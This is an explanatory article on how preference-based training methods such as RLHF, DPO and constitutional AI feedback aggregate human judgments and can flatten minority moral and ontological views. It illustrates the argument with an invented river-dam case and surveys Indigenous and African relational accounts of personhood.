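# Minority moral perspectives in preference data for value learning

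## How human choices are turned into a learned measure of value

Value learning means inferring what an AI system should aim at from evidence about people, such as their choices, instead of writing the aim down by hand. In the form used by companies that build AI assistants, people see pairs of answers and judge which is better. The companies combine these judgments, called preference data, into a learned measure of what is better, which they use to steer the assistant. The usual procedure produces a single measure for everyone, even though people disagree about morality. Whether it misrepresents people with uncommon moral views depends on the details of each step.

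Developers infer the aim from people's choices because nobody can write it down well enough. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that a person cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the idea that choices show values to the economists' notion of revealed preference, which holds that a person's choices show what they prefer and that one number per outcome can represent how much. Since people are inconsistent, AI researchers usually add noise to this model, so that a person picks better options more often but not always.

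Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that random noise is a poor model of how people depart from optimal choice, because they do so in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a question sways them. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that, even with a rule that favours simple explanations, observed choices cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to get what she wants least. So every method of value learning has to assume something about how values lead to choices, and researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether those assumptions hold.

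### An invented case

In an invented case, a member of a small people whose origin accounts describe a river as their ancestor asks an AI assistant for help with a submission on a proposed dam. The assistant's developer shows two candidate answers to 100 annotators, whose judgments it uses in training. Answer A weighs jobs and compensation against the community's attachment to the river. Answer B treats the river as a party to whom people owe duties, and raises the question of who may speak for it. Ninety annotators choose A and ten choose B.

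### From votes to scores

The dominant method for turning such votes into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer begins with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and trains it further on a small set of good example answers. The result is a starting model that can hold a conversation. Then:

1. The developer collects prompts, which are requests of the kind users send.
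2. The starting model generates two or more candidate answers to each prompt.
3. An annotator picks the better answer. The record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.
4. The developer fits a reward model to these records. A reward model is a second model that gives every possible answer a single score.
5. The developer adjusts the starting model so that its answers earn higher scores.

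Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and P(a over b) is the probability that an annotator picks a. This probability depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

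Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For the river pair taken alone, the best fit sets P(A over B) to the observed 90 percent, which requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. (A real reward model is one large network that the developer fits to many prompts at once, so the gap for any single pair would come out somewhat differently.)

A developer who uses this formula assumes that each answer to a prompt has one score that is the same for everybody, and that annotators perceive it imperfectly. Disagreement then counts as noise around that score. A hundred people who each pick A nine times in ten would produce the same expected tally, and the same fitted scores, as ninety people who always pick A and ten who always pick B.

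The formula also implies that odds multiply along a chain. If annotators favour A over B by 9 to 1, and B over a third answer, C, by 2 to 1, then under the formula they must favour A over C by 18 to 1. But a group whose members hold different views can easily prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences. The scores also have no zero point, because adding 5 to each of them changes none of the probabilities. A high score therefore shows that annotators preferred an answer to the alternatives they saw, but not whether any of the alternatives was acceptable.

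Rawat concludes that when comparisons from a mixed population are pooled, the learned score reflects an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining many people's judgments into one result, rather than a neutral "human preference". That rule depends on who was in the sample, which choice model the developer used and how the developer fitted it. It can come close to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others, though developers may never have deliberately chosen that rule.

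### From scores to behaviour

In step 5 the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Without a limit this goes wrong, because training finds odd text that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Writing λ for the weight of the penalty, the ideal result, which Rawat gives in closed form, is:

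new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / λ)

In the river case, if the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, a score gap of ln 9 makes the ideal optimised model favour A by odds of 9^(1/λ) to 1. At λ = 1 the odds are 9 to 1, the same as the vote. At λ = 0.5 they are 81 to 1, and at λ = 0.1 about 3.5 billion to 1. The tenth of annotators who chose B therefore get a tenth of the model's answers only if λ equals 1. But λ is meant to keep the model away from text on which the reward model is unreliable, and it has nothing to do with how many people voted for B.

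Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Solving the equation above for r gives each answer's score in terms of the optimised model's probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because only the difference between scores matters there, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the scores. The developer can then train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer and lowering that of each rejected one relative to the starting model.

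According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shorter method is simpler and often performs well, but a carefully tuned version of the longer one can beat it on harder preference data. The choice between them matters little for the ten annotators, because both methods pull the model towards the same odds when trained on the same 90 to 10 record. Rawat notes that direct preference optimisation contains no theory of whose preferences count.

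### Feedback from a model that reads principles

In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on training language models, Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. This difference is a reason to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better answer.

Often that model works from written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known version of this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A model first criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developer fits a preference model to those comparisons as it would to human ones. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) prints an instruction of this kind from a research project. The judge model receives Claude's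 whole constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, followed by a prompt and several numbered answers. It must explain in two or three sentences which answer is best according to the constitution, and end with that answer's number.

By 2026, AI feedback had replaced much, but not all, of the human feedback used in training. Lambert writes that it became the default after early arguments over whether it worked. He calls the picture mixed for preference data, since academic studies find AI labels comparable to human ones but the leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some later studies favour sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Lambert knows of no study that establishes the right balance across all domains.

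In a January 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses its constitution to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. The post does not include figures for how many rankings come from Claude and how many from people. People are still involved, according to Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on a model's training and testing. A Chinese-language copy of the card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes recruiting crowd workers for preference selection, among other tasks. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still lists a section on crowd workers.

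Rubrics, lists of criteria against which a grader scores an answer, are now used alongside comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers can't simply be checked for correctness. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that either people or models may write the rubric.

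The case for treating AI labels as equivalent to human ones rests largely on easy tasks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that, for summarisation and helpful dialogue, human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between models trained on the two kinds of feedback. Those tasks are very different from a dispute over what a river is. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that seems more relevant here: human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. More data averages out noise but not bias, and a judge model that treats kinship with a river as a figure of speech will probably do so in most of its comparisons.

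### Whose values, once a model does the comparing

Even with human annotators, it was never obvious whose values the procedure transmitted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says annotators have enormous power because their preferences change the model's outputs. But in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They had written instructions for the annotators and answered their questions about hard cases. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) quotes the passage as a clear example of annotators extending the designers' judgment instead of contributing their own.

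Written principles probably give designers more influence over what a system learns to value. Coyne argues that the criteria given to annotators are usually so general ("avoid harmfulness") that they hardly encode any of the designers' preferences, whereas the principles in a constitution are specific enough to encode some. Someone also has to write those principles, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors. It describes itself as a statement of Anthropic's intentions and the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. A developer that invites the public to help write the principles still decides whom to invite.

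The principles also need interpreting. Coyne observes that when a language model judges whether a principle applies, it relies on its pre-training text for the meaning of the words. Suppose a principle favours the answer that shows more respect for the user's culture. The model could choose answer A because it acknowledges the community's attachment, or answer B because it accepts the kinship as real. The choice depends on how the training data uses the word "respect", and a small people will have written very little of that data.

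The ten annotators do lose something when an AI model replaces human voters, because the developer no longer has a record of how people split. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this statistically as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI model does. Rawat adds that the preferences then no longer trace back to any sample of people. A developer with 100 human votes can look up the split and ask who the ten were, which isn't possible when a judge model returns only the number of the best answer.

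### Four places where the ten could be misrepresented

- Who is asked. Ten people chose B here, but a developer recruiting elsewhere might have found none. Nothing in the case requires that even one of the 100 annotators belong to the people whose ancestor the river is.
- How votes are combined. The ten answered the question, and their answers lowered A's lead to 2.2 points. The optimised model may still almost never give B.
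- What the question can record. An annotator who finds B better written and an annotator who holds that the river is kin leave exactly the same mark in the data.
- Who has authority. Members of that people may think both answers wrong, or think that an assistant has no business drafting such a submission. The pipeline gives them no way to change the question, contest the score or refuse the result.

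## What makes a moral perspective a minority perspective

A minority perspective is a moral outlook that few of the people consulted hold. The ten annotators who chose answer B are a minority by count, but the developer has only the count, which shows that they disagree with the other ninety about one pair of answers. They may weigh considerations that everybody recognises differently, or have a different idea of what a river is, and they may not agree with one another. Finding a minority perspective therefore requires some idea of what a moral outlook consists of.

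### Preferences, values, norms and ontologies

Writers on AI and morality often use these four words loosely, and the river case needs them kept apart.

- A preference is a ranking of options, such as answer A over answer B.
- A value is something a person treats as good or important, and therefore as a reason for ranking options one way. Secure jobs can be a value, and so can respect for the dead.
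- A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, such as asking the elders before speaking about the river in public.
- An ontology is an account of what exists, how things relate to each other and which of them can have claims or duties. "The river is our ancestor" belongs to an ontology. So does "the river is a body of water that some people feel attached to", although people who think so rarely need to spell it out.

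*When AI Imagines a Tree*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes ontologies as ways of understanding "what exists and how it matters". The phrase "how it matters" brings values into the definition. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) more firmly separates ontology from values, and also from epistemology, which concerns what people can know and how.

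The view that norms are a by-product of ontology seems too strong as a general claim, because people with different beliefs about what exists often keep the same norm. Two visitors may both fall silent at a grave, one because she thinks the dead can hear and the other because he respects the mourners. The view does fit the river example well, since a rule about asking permission before drawing water makes sense if there is somebody to ask.

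### Three ways to differ from the majority

Suppose one of the ten who chose B is an environmental lawyer. She thinks the river is a body of water and that the people living beside it are the ones a dam would hurt. But some countries have recognised rivers as legal persons, and she expects the submission to have a better chance if it argues on that basis. She shares the majority's ontology but ranks the answers differently. The ninety could follow her reasoning at once, and she might persuade some of them.

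People can also choose the same ranking for different reasons. One annotator picks A because jobs matter most to her, while another picks it because he thinks its measured tone will win the community more respect from officials. They would probably disagree about a new pair in which one answer promised more jobs but treated the community with contempt. A developer who wants to predict their judgments in new cases needs to know their reasons.

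An annotator who holds that the river is kin differs from the majority in ontology. She might choose B because it treats the river as a party. But she might choose A if she believes that only certain elders may speak for the river, her ancestor, and that a machine should not raise the matter in a public document. She would then see B as a trespass and prefer A because it keeps to jobs and compensation, which anyone may discuss. Her vote would match the majority's, but most of them would not recognise her reason as a reason for choosing A.

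A difference in ontology usually brings different reasons, but it may not change the vote. Suppose five of the 100 annotators hold that the river is kin, and three of them choose A while two choose B. Then eight of the ten people who chose B share the majority's ontology, and three of the five who don't share it voted with the majority. A developer who set out to protect the ten would mostly be protecting people like the lawyer.

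The vote leaves out what anthropologists record in a "thick" description. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, explains the term with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a contracting eyelid, which can be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. A thin description records only the contraction, while a thick one includes what the person meant by it and how others would understand it. She objects that much work on AI alignment is thin in this sense because it infers values from behaviour and stated preferences. Anthropologists usually address this by living with the people concerned for one to three years, which she concedes is impractical for AI developers.

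### A minority in which population

A minority group can share the majority's ontology. A vegetarian in a country of meat eaters can agree with a butcher that pigs are animals that feel pain and are not owed funeral rites, but give their pain more weight than he does. A system built on the majority's categories can still represent her view without difficulty.

A view that is rare worldwide may be common in one place. In the river's valley, nearly everyone may believe the river is an ancestor. If the developer had recruited all 100 annotators there and 80 of them had chosen B, the best fit for that pair would put B ahead by ln 4, or about 1.4 points. The annotator who saw only a body of water would then be in the minority. So whoever chooses the annotators also decides, perhaps without noticing, which views will count as minority views.

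In the relational account of identity, a person exists through relations to land, kin, ancestors or community, rather than existing first and entering relations later. Schmer-Galunder writes that most human societies throughout history have understood persons as relational, and that the bounded, autonomous individual is a narrower cultural idea. If so, the relational account may be a minority view mainly among the people whom AI companies consult. But counting societies gives a people of a few thousand the same weight as a nation of a billion, and she doesn't estimate how many people alive today hold such a view.

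She also writes that relational forms of personhood are absent from AI datasets. Her main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose "person" category had 2,833 subcategories. This is good evidence about one influential image collection, but language models learn from a much wider range of text, where the problem seems to be different.

### What four older chatbots left out

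Stanford University (2025) describes how Haghighi, then a doctoral student in computer science, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree. She had in mind a tree with roots but got a trunk with branches and no roots. When she added that she was from Iran, ChatGPT produced a tree in a desert, with stereotypical Iranian patterns but still no roots. Roots appeared only after she began the request with the statement that everything in the world is connected. The paper includes four such images from GPT-4o, one of them for a request written in Persian.

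Adding a nationality changed the decoration and scenery but not the tree's parts. The images illustrate the idea better than they prove it, because photographs of trees seldom show roots. A picture without roots may therefore reflect what cameras capture more than any assumption about what a tree is.

The researchers then put 14 questions to each of four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, the chatbots gave definitions that treated humans as biological individuals, though Bard said that no single answer was universally accepted. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after a question brought up non-Western philosophies. The chatbots also divided Western thought into fairly specific types, such as humanist and rationalist, but used labels as broad as "African ontologies" for the thought of a whole continent.

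Haghighi and colleagues conclude that diverse ontologies were present in the training data but stayed hidden in the outputs. Users had little chance of seeing an alternative unless they already knew of it and asked. But the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try, so their exercise can't distinguish answers a chatbot rarely gives from those it never gives.

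Their other case is the design of Generative Agents, a simulated town that Park and colleagues published in 2023, whose characters run on a language model. Each character has a list of memories. The program ranks them by recency, relevance to the present situation and importance, and passes the top ones to the language model, which decides what the character does next. The language model itself rates importance from 1 to 10. Its instructions give brushing teeth as an example of the mundane end of the scale and a break-up as an example of the important end.

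This design treats a person as an individual with a private store of memories, in which dramatic events count for more than daily ones. No memory can belong to a family or a place. A character's memory of tending a shrine every morning would probably score low because it is routine. The designers wrote these assumptions into the program, so training the language model on more varied text would leave most of them unchanged.

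### What newer models show

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard date from 2022 and 2023. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested eight much newer models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave each model two questionnaires from human psychology and repeated every item ten times.

One 18-statement questionnaire measures whether a person sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. Seeing the world as alive means seeing it as animate and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. A typical statement on this scale is that everything happens for a reason and on purpose. As a group, the models scored below the average of 5,171 human adults on all four scales, and the gap was largest for "alive", the scale closest to the dispute about the river. The human sample was self-selected, English-speaking and mostly from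 the United States, so the models were compared with a fairly American average. Nobody has measured how far they are from people for whom a river is an ancestor.

The researchers also compared two versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The version Meta had trained further as an assistant scored significantly lower on all three. That further training used a reward model built from human preferences, direct preference optimisation, example answers and safety training. The researchers suspect that the effort to make the model harmless caused the drop, but one pair of versions is not enough to tell which part of the training was responsible. The result is consistent with the idea that training on preferences can narrow the range of views about the world in a model's output, even when the initial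 training on text did not.

The other questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions covering 119 positions, and the models agreed completely on 53 of those positions. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese developers, endorsed putting the community's interests before the individual's. Besides values questions like that one, the questionnaire asks about what exists, including whether the natural world has any awareness or purpose.

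Even here the questionnaire's wording favours one ontology. The models agreed that people are interdependent, for instance, but the option they chose describes individuals as "distinct yet fundamentally connected". The questionnaire measures agreement only among the options its designers thought of, so someone who believes that her ties to land and kin make her who she is would find no option that fits, and neither would a model that might have expressed her view.

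The models' answers also changed with their instructions. A model told that it was a philosopher moved towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension, while one told that it was a tax accountant moved towards putting human needs before the rest of nature. After a 171-word prompt drawn from contemplative traditions, the models rated the world as more alive and more often said that nature is conscious. This supports the finding by Haghighi and colleagues, who put single questions to older chatbots, that models can produce other accounts of what exists but only when asked. Neither study tested whether models would then describe the ontology of a particular people accurately.

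### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, gives a name to one way of losing such an outlook. He applies the word "ontology" to AI systems, meaning the commitments built into a system about what exists, how things relate, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Ontological flattening happens when developers turn a contested, situated meaning into a fixed technical category, treat the category as neutral and leave other people little chance to contest it. His diagnosis requires four conditions:

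1. The original meaning is contested, or depends on its context or history.
2. The system fixes it in a restricted category, a stand-in measure, an aggregation rule or a benchmark.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears from the record or turns into noise.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the choice.

The river case meets all four criteria. People dispute what the river is, the reward model reduces that dispute to scores and treats the ten dissenting votes as noise, and the community has no way to challenge the result.

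Mushkani distinguishes flattening from several other problems by the question an investigator would ask. The river examples in this table are invented.

| Diagnosis | Question to ask | In the river case |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Are the outputs wrong or uneven by the standard of the existing categories? | The assistant takes a farmer's attachment to land more seriously than the community's attachment to the river |
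| Measurement error | Does the measure capture what the developer meant it to capture? | Tired annotators click A by mistake |
| Ontological flattening | Should a single category have settled this, and who had the authority to define it? | Every annotator clicks with care, and the river's standing still comes down to which answer reads better |
| Legitimate abstraction | Is the simplification limited, documented and open to revision? | The developer publishes the split, restricts what the score is used for and lets the community demand changes |

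The last row matters because every AI system simplifies, and Mushkani does not object to simplification itself. But his fourth condition makes the diagnosis depend on who has power as well as on what the system can represent. If the developer kept the same reward model but published the dissent and gave the community a right of revision, the system would no longer meet his conditions for flattening, even if the assistant still treated the river as an object. A community might reasonably accept that arrangement. Whether a record can hold what people mean and whether they have any authority over it are still useful to consider separately, because a developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

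Mushkani's evidence shows how flattening can happen, but not how often it does. His cases come from companion projects about AI and images of city streets and public spaces. He chose them for their relevance, and he says they motivate his account but do not validate it.

### Is "ontology" only a word for strong values?

A sceptic could reply that people said to hold a minority moral perspective just care a great deal about something. On that view, the annotator who calls the river kin simply values it very highly, and a developer can represent how much she values it with a large number.

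The sceptic has a point, which some simple algebra brings out. Suppose we judge an outcome x by adding up how well it goes for every party:

W(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x), summed over every party i in the set N

Here uᵢ(x) is how well outcome x goes for party i, and wᵢ is the weight that party receives. People who disagree about values disagree about the u's and the w's. Someone who holds that the river is a party adds a member to N. But the sceptic can remove the river from N and add its weighted term to the welfare of some person who cares about it, after dividing the term by that person's weight. This leaves W unchanged for every outcome, so both theories rank the outcomes identically. Comparisons between outcomes therefore could not show which of the two theories a person holds.

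The theories have different implications when circumstances change. Suppose the river's people move to the city, and their grandchildren stop caring about it. If only people count, the river's term falls to zero, but if the river is a party, the grandchildren still have a duty to it and are failing in it. Money paid to the community may make up for the community's loss, but it would not settle a debt to the river, just as paying one neighbour does not settle the damage to another neighbour's house. The question of who may speak for the river arose in Answer B because that answer treated the river as a party. It would not arise if the river were merely valuable, however great its value.

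People from the same culture can disagree about who the parties to a moral question are. Two people in the same town can agree that killing an innocent person is wrong and still disagree about abortion, because one thinks a foetus is a person and the other does not. Describing the first as putting an unusually high value on foetuses would misstate her belief.

Haghighi and colleagues answer the sceptic with the example of collectivism. A developer can tune a model to put the group before the individual, but the model will still treat humans as biological individuals. In the formula, the tuning changes the weights but not N. A relational account of identity changes more than the list of members, because it denies that anyone can describe a member fully without the others. If the river is part of who a woman is, no one can work out her welfare first and add her connection to the river afterwards.

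Their paper also draws on the anthropologist Annemarie Mol for the more radical idea that people with different ontologies live in different realities instead of holding different views of the same reality. This idea makes the annotators' dispute harder to describe, because they would not be contradicting each other if the river as ancestor and the river as water belonged to separate realities. The answer to the sceptic depends only on the more modest premise that people disagree about who can have claims.

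Calling a moral disagreement ontological does not show that anyone should defer to the dissenting view. A doctrine that ranks castes or races is also an account of who can have moral claims, and Mushkani himself notes that some ontologies deny other people equal standing.

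## Accounts of identity grounded in land and community

Relational accounts of identity vary widely, and the weight each deserves depends on what it claims. Some authors hold that land made people what they are, while others write about community and hardly mention land. They also disagree about who can have a claim on us, who may speak on a matter, and how people come to know what is right.

### Land as law

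Graham (2008), a Kombu-merri scholar from Queensland, starts *Some Thoughts about the Philosophical Underpinnings of Aboriginal Worldviews* (first published in 1999) from two axioms: the land is the law, and you are not alone in the world. In the origin accounts she retells, the earth was bare until Creator Beings woke beneath it and came up. They shaped the landscape by fighting, dancing and making love, taught the first humans how to marry and how to look after land, and then went back into the ground, where they still sleep.

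On this account, every Aboriginal person carries part of the essence of one of those beings. That essence gives her a place in a kinship network, where each position is tied to a point in the landscape, and makes her responsible for renewing part of the plant and animal life there. She finds her individuality within the group. If she acted as a separate entity, she could only watch the world from outside.

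In Graham's account, duties to land come first, and duties among people depend on them. She describes this as a law that no human made and so no human can amend or repeal, and she compares it with the laws of physics. She also holds that it is valid for everyone, because everyone lives on land somewhere and can look after it. A developer who records her view as a local custom that applies only to one group therefore changes its meaning.

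In Graham's account of authority, a community listens to people whose public conduct has been consistently wise, so some opinions carry more weight than others. But these people let others find out for themselves instead of telling them in advance what to do. Graham connects this restraint with the freedom that Aboriginal parents give their children and with a general insistence on personal autonomy.

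Knowledge grows out of what she calls the reflective motive, in which a group considers together why it acts as it does. She says nobody should do this thinking alone or in adversarial debate. An annotator who works alone and chooses between two competing answers is doing something close to both.

Graham quotes Justice Blackburn, an Australian judge who heard a claim by Yolngu clans against a bauxite mine in the Northern Territory. Blackburn praised the clans' system as "a government of laws, and not of men", but ruled against them in 1971. On the evidence, he found it easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan, and he saw nothing in that relationship that his law would count as property. The clans lost partly because he had understood their account of that relationship. In the Mabo case of 1992, the High Court of Australia abandoned his view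 that the common law had no place for native title.

### Land that thinks

Watts (2013), in *Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans*, makes a stronger claim about land. She is Anishnaabe and Haudenosaunee, two peoples of north-eastern North America, and she begins with their origin histories. In the Haudenosaunee history, Sky Woman falls through a hole in the sky, birds lower her towards the water, and a turtle rises so that she can land on its back. She and the turtle then form the earth, which is an extension of their bodies. Watts writes of these events, "This is what happened," and rejects the words "myth" and "legend" for them.

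Vanessa Watts uses the term Place-Thought for the premise that land is alive and thinks, and that humans and other beings get their ability to act from its thoughts. In her account, human flesh is an extension of soil. Humans were the last to arrive, so they had to make agreements with the animals, plants and other beings who already had a working society. She treats clan systems as evidence of those agreements. Clans depend on the place, so peoples without access to the sea have no whale clans.

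Watts writes that, from an Anishnaabe perspective, a river contemplates its own flow. This goes further than answer B in the invented river case, which only treated the river as a party. In her account, people have a duty to keep communicating with the river, for instance through ceremonies. Anyone who speaks about the river should have been listening to it. She writes that colonisation has damaged people's ability to hear.

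The account also has consequences for property. Watts quotes the Anishnaabe Elder Fred Kelly, who says that a person is part of Grandmother Earth, so selling her would mean selling oneself. Kelly calls such a sale illegal under Anishnaabe law. If he is right, the compensation in answer A pays the community for something it had no authority to sell.

Watts also criticizes sympathetic outsiders. Some Western theorists now grant that soil "acts" because other life depends on it, but they deny that it wants or intends anything. Others treat Indigenous histories as lessons about how everything is connected. Watts objects that both groups reserve thought for humans. An AI assistant that tells a user "many Indigenous peoples regard rivers as kin" does much the same, since it reports a belief and leaves open whether rivers are kin. It is hard to see what else a single assistant for the whole world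 could do. It can't tell everyone both that Sky Woman fell from the sky and that geology explains the continents, unless it finds a way to treat both as true.

### Learning what to do from a particular place

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist from northern Canada, uses the term "grounded normativity" in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) for the ethical knowledge that comes from practices on the land and long experience of them. The Dene word for land covers people and animals as well as rocks, lakes and rivers, so land is a set of relationships to which humans belong. Humans have obligations to the other members much as they do to each other.

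People who learn ethics in this way learn by taking part, for instance in a hunt, where they see what others do with the animal and what they leave alone. Written principles would be a poor substitute, and someone who had memorised them all without doing any of the work would have little standing to instruct others. Coulthard also distrusts the recognition that states offer to Indigenous peoples, because the state keeps the power to set its terms. He was writing about Canada, but the same objection would apply to a company that added "Dene values" to its training data and still made every decision itself.

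The Cherokee philosopher Brian Burkhart applies a similar idea to philosophy. In a 2004 essay, he contrasted Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "We are, therefore I am". His book *Indigenizing Philosophy through the Land* (2019) develops the idea that being and knowing both arise from particular land, which he calls locality. He criticises philosophers who write as if their ideas came from no particular place. In his view, a claim's meaning depends partly on where it comes from, and people who know a place have a standing to speak about it that a clever stranger lacks. A language model that blends text from everywhere into one set of parameters would be an extreme case of what he criticises.

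### A river with its own representatives

Whakapapa is the Māori term for genealogy and for the wider ordering of the world by descent. It links living people to their ancestors and to mountains, rivers and gods. When Māori introduce themselves formally, they often name their mountain and river before giving their own name. A person is part of these lines of descent and has duties of care towards their kin, who include the river. People with the right to speak about a place are usually connected to it by descent.

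The idea extends to knowledge. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026) reports on the technologist Amber Craig, who treats information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, with a life force, a genealogy and *tapu*, a sacredness that restricts its use. People look after such information but do not own it. A fact about a river, for example, came from someone, so that person's descendants may have a say in who repeats it.

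A reader might suspect that claims like these are too poetic to have definite consequences. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 shows that they can have very definite ones. Whanganui Māori had been petitioning Parliament about the Whanganui River since the 1870s, and the Act gave effect to their settlement with the Crown, the New Zealand state. Its main provisions are these:

- The river, Te Awa Tupua, is an indivisible and living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and metaphysical elements.
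- It is a legal person, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.
- An office called Te Pou Tupua acts and speaks in the river's name. It consists of two people, one nominated by the *iwi* (tribes) with interests in the river and the other by the Crown, and they must act in the river's interests.
- The parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned now belong to the river itself.
- Officials who make certain decisions about the river have to take account of four values. One of them is the Whanganui saying *Ko au te Awa, ko te Awa ko au*: I am the river and the river is me.

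If the invented river had this status, answer A would contain an ordinary professional error. A submission on the dam that weighed jobs against the community's attachment would omit the river as a party, which is the same mistake as omitting a landowner. Many of the ninety annotators probably found the question of who may speak for the river fanciful, but it could then be answered by naming two people.

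The Act does not change existing private property rights in the river or anyone's rights to the water. A hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the river's headwaters continued under its existing permissions. In the weighted sum W(x), Parliament added the river to the set of parties N without fixing its weight.

Legal personality also translates the iwi's relationship with the river into the terms of English-derived law. Companies have the same status, so it does not express the idea that the river is an ancestor. The Crown nominates one of the river's two representatives. Coulthard's suspicion of recognition on the state's terms therefore has some force here, but Whanganui iwi negotiated and accepted the arrangement, and they got their own saying into the statute.

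### Persons made by other persons

African philosophers have developed relational accounts in which community has much of the role that land has for Graham. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, wrote the best-known one in 1984. He held that the community defines someone as a person, and that no isolated quality such as reason, will or memory can. A newborn is not yet a person in this sense. She becomes one by taking on obligations, and she can succeed to varying degrees or fail.

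In Menkiti's view, elders are more fully persons than the young, and the dead remain persons for as long as the living remember them and maintain relationships with them. People gain moral knowledge by growing up within a community's rules, so older people generally have more of it. Giving each annotator one vote fits this view poorly, because a 19-year-old's vote counts as much as her grandmother's and her ancestors have no vote.

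Many people will find the idea of degrees of personhood alarming, and some African philosophers do too. Kwame Gyekye, who drew on the thought of the Akan in Ghana, replied that Menkiti had given the community far too large a role in making someone a person. He agreed that people are social by nature, but thought they also have capacities for reason and choice that no community confers, and that they can use these to criticise their community's rules.

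Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, turned ideas widespread in sub-Saharan Africa into a general moral theory. In a 2007 paper he proposed that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. People are in harmony when they share an identity, by thinking of themselves as "we" and pursuing projects together, and show solidarity, by helping each other for the other's sake. He offers this as a theory that philosophers anywhere, whatever their descent, can test by argument, not as a description of what any one people believes.

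Metz thinks the judgment that there is something wrong with deciding policy despite dissent, when people could have sought consensus, is more common in Africa than in the West. Someone who shares that judgment would object to the 90 to 10 vote whichever answer won, though she might have no objection to answer A itself. In Metz's theory, a being has moral standing because it can take part in harmonious relationships, at least by receiving other people's help, and it is doubtful whether anyone can help a river for its own sake. So she could reject the claim that the river is a party and still think the ten had been wronged.

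*Ubuntu*, a word for humanness in several southern African languages, usually comes with the proverb that a person is a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI governance in a 2020 paper. He argues that AI research inherited a view of the person as a rational individual, and that this view has helped to justify treating people judged less rational as less than persons. He would base personhood on relationships instead. That would mean judging a system by how it affects relations between people, including who was shut out of its design and who gained power through it, as well as by how well it gives individual users what they want.

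### Machines as kin, and an artificial Elder

Since these accounts already include non-human relatives, some Indigenous authors have asked whether AI could be one. In their 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista, Pechawis and Kite draw on Cree, Lakota and Hawaiian knowledge and propose a "circle of relationships" that includes computational creations, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They add that such relationships do not generalise, because each belongs to a territory, its protocols and its genealogies.

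The Indigenous Protocol and AI position paper, which Lewis edited in 2020, came out of workshops on the same theme. *AI and relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post about the paper, quotes the suggestion that developers may think they are building a product when they are building a relationship, and that they should attend to that relationship. The paper's guidelines emphasise that protocols for such relationships differ between communities.

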